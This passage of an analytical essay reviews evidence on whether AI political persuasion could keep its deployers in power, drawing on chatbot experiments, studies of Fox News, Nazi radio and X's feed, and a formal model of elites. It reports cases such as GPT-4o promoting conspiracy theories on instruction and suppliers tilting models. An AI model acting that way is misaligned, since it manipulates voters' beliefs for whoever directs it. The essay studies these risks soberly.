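In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They then discussed the split with the chatbot and could revise it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for the two groups whose allocations changed most.

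| Service (Fisher and colleagues) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (could be zero) |

Both groups moved against the usual preferences of their own party. This may be partly because they treated the chatbot as an adviser, since 48% asked for its opinion on the budget. Participants who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who did not, which suggests that noticing bias may not protect users from it. This evidence is weak, because the researchers did not control who noticed.

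Fisher and colleagues made their chatbots strongly partisan by telling them what to favour on each subject. Potter and colleagues instead tested the slant that commercial models already had. Their study included 935 registered voters and took place before Biden withdrew from the 2024 race. Of these voters, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Nearly 20% of those who had leaned towards Trump became less favourable to him, and 24% of the neutral participants moved to Biden.

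A 3.9-point change in the lead equals about 2 voters in 100 switching sides, which is more than the 1.3 pp that each of Lin and colleagues' chatbots achieved in the United States when used to persuade. The two studies used different candidates, months and questions, so I would not conclude that chatbots shift voters more when they are not being used to persuade. It is also uncertain whether the slant caused the shift. Neutral voters moved further when the model's answers leaned more towards Biden, but this is only a correlation, and Potter and colleagues say that other features of the models could have mattered.

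## What control of broadcasting and social media feeds did for those who held it

No study of AI persuasion has followed a party or company long enough to see whether persuasion strengthened its position for years. Researchers have done this for older media, sometimes over several elections, and have often measured votes instead of stated opinions.

Researchers measure a channel's effect by comparing places that received it with places that missed it for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a hill that blocked the signal. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not show the effect, because people who choose a conservative channel are usually conservative already.

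### Votes gained and lost through television

Fox News, Rupert Murdoch's conservative American channel, launched in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, so neighbouring towns got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox had arrived than in those where it had not. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference in trend before Fox launched.

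Only about 35% of households could get Fox in 2000, so it raised the Republican vote share nationally by just 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this probably decided the election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover, so the channel seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook, not just their opinion of Bush.

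Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns that study had counted as lacking Fox News did have it. Their updated estimate is 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points, which is smaller but still enough to matter in the 2000 election.

They based their own estimate on Fox's channel number. New channels often took the next free number, so Fox could be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another, and people watch low-numbered channels more. A channel number one standard deviation lower added 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week and raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people it drew in. Fox's number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996 or how much Fox local satellite subscribers watched. Those subscribers all had the same national line-up, so if cable companies had given Fox low numbers in places that already liked it, satellite subscribers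 there should have watched more of it too.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people prefer news that suits their views, and their views move towards the news they watch. According to the model, taking Fox off cable would have cut the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and the channel became more conservative. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu explained that the effect of small changes in viewing becomes large when scaled up to everything people watch. This scaling is the estimate's weak point, because the larger figures are too high if someone's first few minutes of viewing a week persuade them more than later ones.

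These effects are larger than the effect of campaign contact in general elections, for which Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is zero. The difference may be because a cable subscriber can watch Fox every evening for years.

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without access to NTV, adjusting for other measured differences. It found that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. An earlier version of the paper (2009) also found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than others who had stated the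 same voting intentions a month earlier.

The effect is many times larger than that of Fox in 2000. The government party was only a few months old, so voters had little other information about it, and people without NTV had no other national channel independent of the government. These results suggest that a government that wants to stay in office could gain more by shutting down one critical channel than by making its own channels more persuasive.

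### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

In Germany, control of radio passed from the democratic government to the Nazis. According to *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), radio carried mostly cultural and educational programmes until 1929. That year, nationalists campaigned for a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by adding political news slanted in its own favour. It gave the Nazis and the Communists no airtime. Hitler took over the stations after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, and they broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the March election.

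The researchers estimated how strong the radio signal was in each locality from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. They followed the same localities through several elections, so a lasting difference between two towns, such as religion, could not by itself explain why their votes changed differently. They also checked that radio had no effect on outcomes before it carried political news.

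| Election (Adena and colleagues) | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio lowered the Nazis' vote share by about 4 percentage points in 1930 and raised it by about 3 in 1933. The 1933 gain was roughly a quarter of the party's total rise since the election four months earlier. That is a large effect for five weeks of broadcasts, especially since the propaganda mainly targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

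By March 1933, the government had also suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings. Terror could explain the result only if it had increased more in places with a good radio signal. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

Adena and colleagues found that five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed the effect on votes of more than three years of earlier pro-government news. The advantage went to whoever controlled the transmitters at the time. This makes control very valuable, but it is also a reason to doubt that persuasion alone lasts once control is lost.

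Elections after March 1933 can't be used to measure support for the regime, so the researchers used other records. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans denounced them. On average, radio increased both. Its effect was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which the researchers judged partly from pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced deportations and letters.

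Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from persuasion, or from dissuasion where listeners rejected the message. Propaganda can also work without changing anyone's mind, by signalling that the authorities will not punish certain acts, but such a signal would not reduce denunciations anywhere.

### Effects that outlasted the exposure

Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. It showed only entertainment, and he did not run for office until 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access were more likely to vote for his party that year, and that the difference persisted for five elections, long after the other areas had also gained access.

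The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children grew up to be less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded, and the researchers think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. Angelucci and De Sio (2023) revisit this explanation in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*. They argue that the legacy was more cultural than political, and conclude that concern about pluralism should extend from news and talk shows to the values that entertainment presents. On either account, the programmes helped Berlusconi without arguing for him. The effect outlasted the difference in exposure, but Berlusconi owned the network throughout, so the case doesn't show whether it would have outlasted his control.

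Schools give a government even longer to shape beliefs. *Polarization by Design* cites Cantoni and colleagues' 2017 study of China's school curriculum as an example of forming preferences directly through teaching. China has no competitive national elections, so research there can provide evidence about whether beliefs last, but not whether they win votes.

Social media platforms choose what their users see first, though they rarely write it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Elon Musk's platform. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed, with posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. The researchers paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 active American users completed the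 study.

| Outcome (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm switched on, pp | Algorithm switched off, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (could be chance) |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (could be chance) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (could be chance) |

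Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected which party people identified with, and the researchers did not measure votes. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off probably had different effects because users followed new accounts while it was on. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Users who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.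 This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

However, the researchers tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different groups of users. The "on" result comes from about 1,200 users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, and the "off" result from the other three-quarters of the sample, most of whom had probably just kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but they acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they could not measure, such as a desire for control.

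The experiment also does not show that Musk ordered a conservative slant. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm designed to hold attention might favour such content without anybody intending it.

### Repeated contact with someone people trust

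Social media creators, who build a following with their own videos, are neither blunt nor slow, unlike the older tools of persuasion described in *Polarization by Design*. *How social media creators shape mass politics* tested the effects of months of contact with creators on 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. Between August and December 2024, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators. One group was assigned progressive creators who talked mostly about politics, a second was assigned progressive creators who talked mostly about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally about policy, and a third was assigned creators who avoided politics. Many participants could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos, and these participants watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

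Both kinds of progressive creator moved the quiz-takers' policy views left by about 0.1 standard deviations around election time. In January, participants still gave about 10 percentage points more of their donations to liberal over conservative causes. Those who followed the political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Neither kind raised turnout, either in participants' own reports or in official voter files.

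Followers of the non-political creators became more conservative, probably because the quizzes made them spend more time on social media when right-wing content was popular. The shift towards Harris was clearest in comparison with this group, so part of the difference comes from this group moving right.

The mostly apolitical creators posted far fewer political videos than the political ones but changed policy views about as much. Participants rated them as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt most connected to their creators. Trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. Still, an AI assistant that helps someone with recipes and job applications for two years is more like these mostly apolitical creators than like Fox News.

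The effect, 0.1 standard deviations, was modest for months of contact. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, it would be 2.5 points, less than the effect that remained a month after a single AI conversation about British policy. The questions and people were different, but the comparison does not support the idea that each further round of persuasion moves people as much as the first.

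### Whether control kept anyone in office

Most of these studies found that a medium shifted votes. It is much harder to show that the medium kept its controller in office, or that its effects lasted after the controller lost it.

| Medium | Votes shifted | Incumbent kept in office | Effect after exposure or control ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Yes | Possibly in 2004, not in 2008 | Not tested |
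| NTV in Russia | Yes, against the government | No, it cost the government votes | Not tested |
| German radio until 1932 | Yes | No, the governing parties lost their majority in 1930 | Reversed within five weeks |
| German radio from 1933 | Yes | Impossible to separate from force | Not tested |
| Mediaset | Yes | Only at times | Outlasted the head start, but Berlusconi kept the network |
| X's algorithm | Not measured | Not measured | Probably lasts through followed accounts |
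| Social media creators | Reported votes only | Not tested | Donations still affected in January |

The best example of an incumbent who may have been saved by persuasion is George W. Bush in 2004. He beat John Kerry by about 2.4 percentage points, so if Fox News really added 3.59 points to his vote share, he would have lost the popular vote without it. The model's estimate of Fox's effect is even larger for 2008, but the Republicans still lost by about 7 points after a financial crisis and an unpopular war. Fox may have narrowed the defeat, but it did not protect the party from the consequences of its record. Berlusconi also lost elections in 1996 and 2006, despite owning television channels.

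In Germany, too, control of radio shifted votes but did not decide who held power. In the September 1930 election, the democratic government's broadcasting monopoly reduced the Nazi vote by 4 points, but the centrist parties still lost their majority because they had lost so much support in the Depression. Hitler later became chancellor through negotiations among politicians, after his party had lost ground in an election. Radio then helped the Nazis in the last partly free election. Within months of taking office, Hitler's government had outlawed the other parties and closed independent newspapers, so it no longer needed to win elections.

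Like the campaign experiments, these studies provide little evidence on how well rivals can fight back. If the Democrats changed their national strategy in response to Fox, the change would have affected towns with and without the channel alike, so comparing those towns would not show its effect.

### How far AI resembles older media

The most obvious difference between AI and television is that an AI system can answer objections. In the British experiments, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a written message. *Polarization by Design* predicts that AI will make persuasion more precise as well as cheaper, but using personal data has so far produced only small gains, which gives little support to the prediction about precision. Older media could also change quickly. German radio switched political sides almost at once, much as an owner can change a chatbot's hidden instructions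 overnight.

The privacy of conversations with AI assistants may matter more than precise targeting. Fox's broadcasts were public, so Martin and Yurukoglu could measure their slant from transcripts, and a rival party could watch them and respond. Rivals cannot listen to a voter's conversations with an assistant. They can ask it test questions, but its answers may depend on who seems to be asking.

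The strongest reason to expect a smaller effect from AI is that people can choose among several assistants. Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and NTV had a smaller effect on people who used other sources of political news. The influence of German radio reversed under a monopoly. If rival assistants lean in different directions, or if users check one against another, none should have the power of a sole broadcaster.

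But choice protects people only if they use it. X let users switch feeds in a moment, and 76% of those in the experiment had been on the default algorithmic feed. Someone who picks an AI assistant because it writes good code may never compare its answers about taxes with another assistant's. When people do choose by politics, they tend to choose what they already agree with, and in Martin and Yurukoglu's model this widens divisions instead of cancelling the slant. Several brands also help less if they share an owner. The same model predicts that cable news could influence elections substantially more if its ownership became more concentrated.

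A political slant may drive away customers. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have attracted the most viewers if its slant had been much more centrist. Fox either accepted a smaller audience or misjudged what viewers wanted, but it stayed on the air. An AI assistant that lectured its users about politics would presumably drive many of them away. An AI company would lose far fewer users over a slight lean that they did not notice.

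The AI experiments and the television studies also measure different amounts of exposure, so a 9-point effect from a chatbot and a half-point effect from Fox do not show that the chatbot is 18 times as powerful. The AI experiments measure the effect of minutes of concentrated argument, while the television studies measure the effect of years of ordinary viewing. In everyday life, a Fox viewer may watch political programmes for hours a week, while most people use assistants mainly for things other than politics.

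Researchers could study AI assistants the way they studied radio, but it would be harder. Companies usually release a chatbot to a whole country at once, so researchers can't compare neighbouring towns with and without it. The closest equivalent would be a sudden change in a popular assistant's political slant. Researchers could then compare how votes changed in districts where many people already used the assistant and in districts where few did. They would need the company to release usage figures by district.

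## How persuasion could keep its deployers in power

Owning a television network did not stop Silvio Berlusconi from losing elections. To keep someone in power longer, AI persuasion would have to give them an advantage that rivals could neither copy nor undo. Hackenburg and colleagues describe one way this could favour deployers and another that could favour suppliers in discussing their 2026 contest between AI and skilled people. They also describe how AI persuasion could spread power more widely.

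### Better access, or control of the model

Deployers gain if they have better access to persuasive AI than their rivals. The best systems may go first to large companies, well-funded campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influencing people. Because AI beat even expert persuaders, these actors could use it to replace, not just assist, the people they pay to persuade by text.

AI's lead over skilled human persuaders is a rough estimate of the advantage sole access would give. That lead was about 5 or 6 percentage points on British policies at first, and much less months later. But sole access would be hard to keep, because a small open model could be made about as persuasive as a recent commercial one, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025.

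A rich party's advantage in reaching voters may last longer. Suppose each side's chatbot moves stated votes by 1.3 pp, as in the American experiment, and the governing party talks with 20% of voters while its rival can afford only 5%. The governing party gains about 0.26 pp and loses about 0.07 pp to its rival, for a net gain of about 0.2 pp, or one vote in 500.

AI suppliers could gain even if every party had equal access to the same models, because suppliers decide which positions a model will argue for and how well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show how much these decisions matter in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and raised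 belief by 11.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused.

Adding one instruction, to use only accurate arguments, also favoured one side. GPT-4o's effect fell to 4.6 points when it promoted a theory but stayed at about 11 when it argued against one. Nearly all the theories were false, so an accuracy rule was bound to hurt the case for them. A supplier that wanted to weaken an opposition party could write a rule that sounded equally reasonable, such as a ban on criticising the economy without citing official statistics.

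Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's forbid eroding civic participation, according to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily models help users who want to shift power. Such rules would hinder a governing party that wanted to use a commercial model to entrench itself. They also leave a company to decide what counts as illegitimate.

A party that suspected its supplier of deliberately making its model less persuasive could test this by randomly assigning people to that model or a competitor's, with both arguing for the party. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the party would need about 3,500 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. A national campaign could run a test that large and change supplier if the competitor's model did better. People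 who ask an assistant about the election at home will not run such a test, so a supplier has more freedom with its own users than with a party that hires its model.

AI could also spread power more widely. If persuasion becomes cheap, small charities and grassroots activists can compete with organisations that have far more money. Because AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, it could also leave citizens better informed.

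Hackenburg and colleagues' data cast some doubt on the hope that persuasive AI will inform people. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. So people cannot be relied on to filter out false claims, and how much they really learn depends on whoever builds and directs the AI. Even so, an AI that makes some mistakes might improve on existing political advocacy, much of which is selective or misleading.

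### A model of rulers who can buy public opinion

Whether cheap persuasion favours those in power or their challengers depends partly on how rivals respond. Nadav Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* models this mathematically, starting with a single elite that always governs.

In each period the elite wants either policy 1 or policy 0, depending on circumstances, and the chance that it wants policy 1 is π. A share p of the public supports policy 1. Policy 1 goes through if p is above ½, and policy 0 does if p is below ½. At exactly ½, the elite can choose. Getting the policy it wants is worth H to the elite.

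Before the decision, the elite can pay to change p. The cost, c, depends only on how far the elite moves opinion. It is zero if opinion doesn't move, and it is convex, meaning that each further step costs more than the one before. Convexity is plausible because a campaign will usually start with the people who are easiest to find and persuade.

In the final period, the elite has no future to plan for. If the majority already wants the elite's preferred policy, the elite does nothing. Otherwise, it moves opinion to exactly ½, provided the cost is no more than the benefit, H. Going further would cost more and gain nothing. The elite's reach, Δ, is the furthest it will move opinion. At that distance the cost equals the benefit, so c(Δ) = H, or Δ = c⁻¹(H).

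For his numerical results, Kunievsky uses the cost kx², where x is the distance and k scales the cost of persuasion. If H = 1, the reach is 1 ÷ √k. Suppose the elite wants policy 1, which 35% of the public supports. The elite then has to move opinion by 0.15 to reach 50%.

| k | Reach | Cost of raising support from 0.35 to 0.5 | What the elite does | Majority that a rival with the same k would leave alone |
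|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.25 | Leaves opinion as it is | 60% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Raises support to 0.5 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | Raises support to 0.5 | 100% |

At k = 100, the change would cost the elite 2.25 for a policy worth 1, so the elite gives up the policy. At k = 25, the same change costs 0.56, so it is worth making.

An elite that plans ahead may choose to weaken its own majority. Suppose that k = 25 and support for policy 1 is again 35%, but this time the elite wants policy 0, which 65% of the public already supports. There is a 50% chance that the elite will want policy 1 next period, and it values the next period at 90% of this one. Its best choice is then to raise support for policy 1 to about 40%, which costs about 0.05 now and saves about 0.13 in expected costs later.

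Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. He calls this a polarization pull. An evenly divided public is useful to an elite that may change its mind, because the elite can then get either policy without further persuasion.

This result is less relevant to entrenchment than it first appears. A party that wants to stay popular does not expect to want the opposite next year, so it has no use for a public whose opinions it can easily reverse. The version of the model with two competing elites fits entrenchment better.

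### Two elites and the positions a rival leaves alone

The two elites, A and B, take turns in power and always want opposite policies. Only the elite in power can move public opinion. This makes an even split in opinion dangerous for A, because B can switch to the opposite policy as soon as it takes over, without having to persuade anyone.

A may therefore prefer to push opinion far enough from ½ that B will not find it worthwhile to reverse the shift. The required distance is Δ, at which moving opinion back to the middle costs B as much as its preferred policy is worth. Kunievsky calls the positions ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ "semi-locks". At k = 25, the semi-locks are at 70% support for policy 1 and 30% support.

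Getting there is expensive when both elites have the same costs. Moving opinion by Δ from an even split costs A exactly H, which is more than A can expect to gain in the next period. The move is worthwhile only if opinion is already a good part of the way there. With the same numbers as before (k = 25, a 50% chance of still wanting the policy, and a 10% discount on the future), an elite that wants policy 1 and inherits 57% support would pay 0.42 to raise it to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.45. An elite that inherits 55% would have to pay 0.56, so it would leave opinion alone.

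In Kunievsky's model, a technology that makes persuasion cheaper for both elites makes policies harder to lock in. The majority an elite needs to be safe from a rival rises from 60% at k = 100 to 100% at k = 4 (last column of the table). When Kunievsky solves the model numerically over a long horizon, high costs leave large regions where neither elite moves opinion, while low costs bring opinion to an even split because neither elite can deter the other.

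### When only one side has cheap persuasion

Kunievsky gives both elites the same cost function. The following extension is not in his paper and uses invented numbers, but it is closer to the fear that deployers could keep themselves in power. Suppose shifting support by x costs kx², with k = 4 for the incumbent and k = 100 for its rival. The incumbent can move support from 0.5 to just above 0.6 for about 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Undoing this would cost the rival slightly more than 100 × 0.1² = 1, which is more than it would gain. The incumbent has therefore locked in the policy for about 4% of what one period of it is worth. If the rival also had k = 4, it could reverse the move for about 0.04, and no majority short of unanimity would be safe from reversal.

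With this cost function, the price of locking in a policy from an even split is H times the incumbent's k divided by the rival's k. If persuasion becomes five times cheaper for both, the price stays the same. The incumbent's cost relative to the rival's therefore matters more than how cheap persuasion has become.

The one exception favours challengers. A lock works only if the incumbent can raise support high enough to make reversing it unprofitable for the rival, and support cannot exceed 100%. Once the rival's persuasion cost, k, falls below 4, it can profitably reverse even unanimous opinion, however low the incumbent's own cost is. A challenger could therefore break the lock without the best AI available, as long as its AI brought k below 4.

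The model also assumes that opinion stays where an elite moves it, but most of the effect in the experiments faded within months. If only a third of the shift in support remained when the rival took over, the incumbent would have to raise support to just above 80% to leave it at 60%, at a cost of 0.36, nine times as much as before. If only a seventh remained, as in the ten-month follow-up, it would need an impossible 120%. An incumbent could keep persuading instead, but in the model it can do that only while it governs.

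A bigger problem for the question of who stays in power is that the model assumes the elites take turns. An elite that locks in 90% support for its policy still hands over power in the next period. So the model can explain how a policy outlasts its makers, as Roosevelt hoped Social Security would, but not how a party keeps office.

Treating p as support for the governing party and letting elections decide who rules would not fix this, because only the ruler can move opinion in this model. An incumbent with a majority would face no one who could take it away, so the conclusion that persuasion entrenches rulers would follow almost directly from the assumption. Kunievsky also does not estimate the costs or benefits from data, and nobody seems to have measured k for a real campaign. The model does give a reason to look at differences between rivals, which experiments with a single chatbot leave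 out.

### What people do when they hear both sides

No published experiment appears to have let each voter talk with chatbots from two competing candidates. The closest evidence comes from disputes over facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. In others, two AI debaters took opposite sides and replied to each other over three rounds.

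Participants who started with the right answer kept it in only 49% of the 140 sessions where a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one. Hearing a second AI helped, with accuracy rising from 63% to 70% in debates but falling from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptical participants showed no clear difference in how often their answers changed for better or worse.

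*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that people can use AI debates to correct themselves. These results are encouraging for premise 4 because they suggest that an opposing AI removes much of a misleading AI's effect. But a claim about masks has a right answer, and one debater had the better evidence. Whether a government deserves another term may have no right answer, so the two sides could cancel out, or the side with the more persuasive model could win. Rahman and colleagues' participants also had to hear both sides for the same number of rounds, while voters can stop listening to either side.

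Rival campaigns are more likely to reach a person days apart than at the same moment. Costello and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, in which GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory and its false claims were then rebutted in a second conversation. In the experiment with a version of the model stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, ending below where it began. With the ordinary model, it rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

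An opposition party might correct false beliefs less effectively than the second AI did in this experiment. The researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI could address every false claim in the conversation. An opposition party would seldom know what the governing party's chatbot had told a particular voter, and the voter would have less reason to believe the opposition's claim that the chatbot had misled them. The correction in the experiment also came immediately after the first conversation. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that beliefs produced by AI are not unusually hard to change.

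A smaller study suggests that people are less likely to change their opinion if one chatbot gives them both sides. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking with a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants in three groups, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

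Opponents can also make a chatbot less persuasive without arguing about policy, by telling people that it is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing only that the persuader was an AI made little difference, but disclosing that it was there to persuade cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. Participants who were told this argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind it. They also wrote slightly more messages and did not leave sooner.

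*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before the conversation, and one of its studies added a condition that also explained the particular chatbot's purpose. This fills a gap in Chen and colleagues' earlier test, in which the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI but not that it was meant to change people's minds. Warnings cost much less than a competing chatbot, and an opposition party, a newspaper or an electoral commission could give them. But the remaining effect of 6.3 points is still large for political persuasion, so disclosure reduces the incumbent's advantage without removing it.

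### When each side has its own audience

A counterargument can persuade only the voters who hear it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) favors a single assistant that both sides trust, and that makes the strongest case for each, over several conflicting assistants trusted by hostile groups. If government supporters use one assistant and opposition supporters use another, the two sides may receive equal amounts of persuasion even though no voter hears both cases. Each party would then find it easier to keep its own supporters and harder to win over the other's. A party with a secure majority would benefit, but one that had won narrowly would gain little.

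*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a formal model of an AI assistant that gives politically tilted advice. In the model, the tilt does the most harm to people whose political preferences conflict with their beliefs about the facts, and less to people whose preferences and beliefs agree, which is the opposite of what the usual worry about echo chambers would suggest. Better-informed people also receive less tilted advice.

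If the model is right, voters who like the governing party but believe it has handled the economy badly would be especially susceptible to persuasion. These voters often decide whether a government survives, and an assistant that talked them out of a justified complaint would help the government stay in power despite its record, which is close to what entrenchment means. This prediction is theoretical, and the experiments on slanted assistants did not examine these voters separately.

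### Stopping the other side from replying

In a competitive democracy, the governing party usually cannot choose which assistants people use. Its rivals can use similar software, publish examples of slanted answers and ask courts to stop abuses. A government that controls which assistants are available faces far fewer of these obstacles.

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) explains how rulers can rely on persuasion without giving up control. The dictators it describes use less mass violence than earlier ones and raise their popularity by convincing the public that they are competent. They spread propaganda and buy off or censor the informed people who might contradict it. Many first won office in elections and kept up a democratic facade. They harass opposition activists, accuse them of invented crimes and encourage them to emigrate, but do not jail them in the thousands.

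In this account, propaganda works because the people who know it is false stay quiet. A chatbot could help with the propaganda, but silencing critics takes money, courts or police. AI assistants also create a new problem for rulers who rely on this silence, because an assistant trained on foreign newspapers can describe the government's failures to anyone who asks. These rulers would have to deal with the assistant's supplier much as they deal with a newspaper editor, by pressuring the company or blocking its product.

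Kunievsky's model with unequal costs helps show why silencing opponents is so useful. In it, an incumbent whose persuasion cost one twenty-fifth as much as its rival's could entrench itself at almost no cost. The incumbent could create the same gap without AI by making the opposition's persuasion 25 times more expensive, for example by closing its newspapers and banning its accounts. Some of this can happen in democracies too. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their checks on who may contact users, and whoever sets those checks could let one party's chatbot through and block another's.

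*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* reaches a similar view from a sceptical starting point. It predicts that most people will go on following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. It argues that AI will matter more because it makes monitoring and propaganda cheaper for actors with few resources, and because regimes that control the technology will build their preferred narratives into it.

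Controlling information also has drawbacks for the ruler, according to FREE Policy Briefs' account of internet censorship in Russia. Closing off communication harms the economy, and by one estimate government-imposed internet shutdowns cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025. A government that restricts free media too tightly also loses information it needs to govern well.

Controlled assistants might ease both problems. A government could let people use AI for work and censor only political topics. If it could read people's conversations with assistants, it might also learn about lost jobs, unpaid pensions and bad hospitals while hiding these problems from everyone else. It is uncertain whether any government can do this well, because people who suspect that officials are reading will be less frank.

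Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to enforce their rule, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Persuasion might help keep police officers and officials loyal, but they are unusually well placed to know when official claims are false, because they see what the government does.

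### Persuasion and the wider fear of concentrated power

Some writers expect AI to concentrate power through much more than propaganda. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company with more data and computing power builds better systems, which extend its lead until it is nearly impossible to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, coups by people already in office, and leading countries or companies that turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance.

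Little of this needs persuasion, because a ruler with an automated army that always obeys would not have to win over voters or the officers in Lian's argument. So chatbot experiments provide almost no evidence for or against these scenarios, and someone can reasonably worry about automated coups while doubting that chatbots will decide elections.

The argument about compounding also applies poorly to public opinion, because most of a change in opinion disappears within months, whereas data centres remain after a company has built them. Persuasion would compound only if it gained its deployer something more durable. For example, the deployer might win an election, gain influence over AI suppliers once in government, and then win again with help from those suppliers' assistants. *PowerBench* cites work by MacAskill and Assadi on lock-in of this general kind, in which those who hold political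 power shape the institutions that keep them in power. Each step is possible, but no study has observed the whole sequence with AI persuasion.

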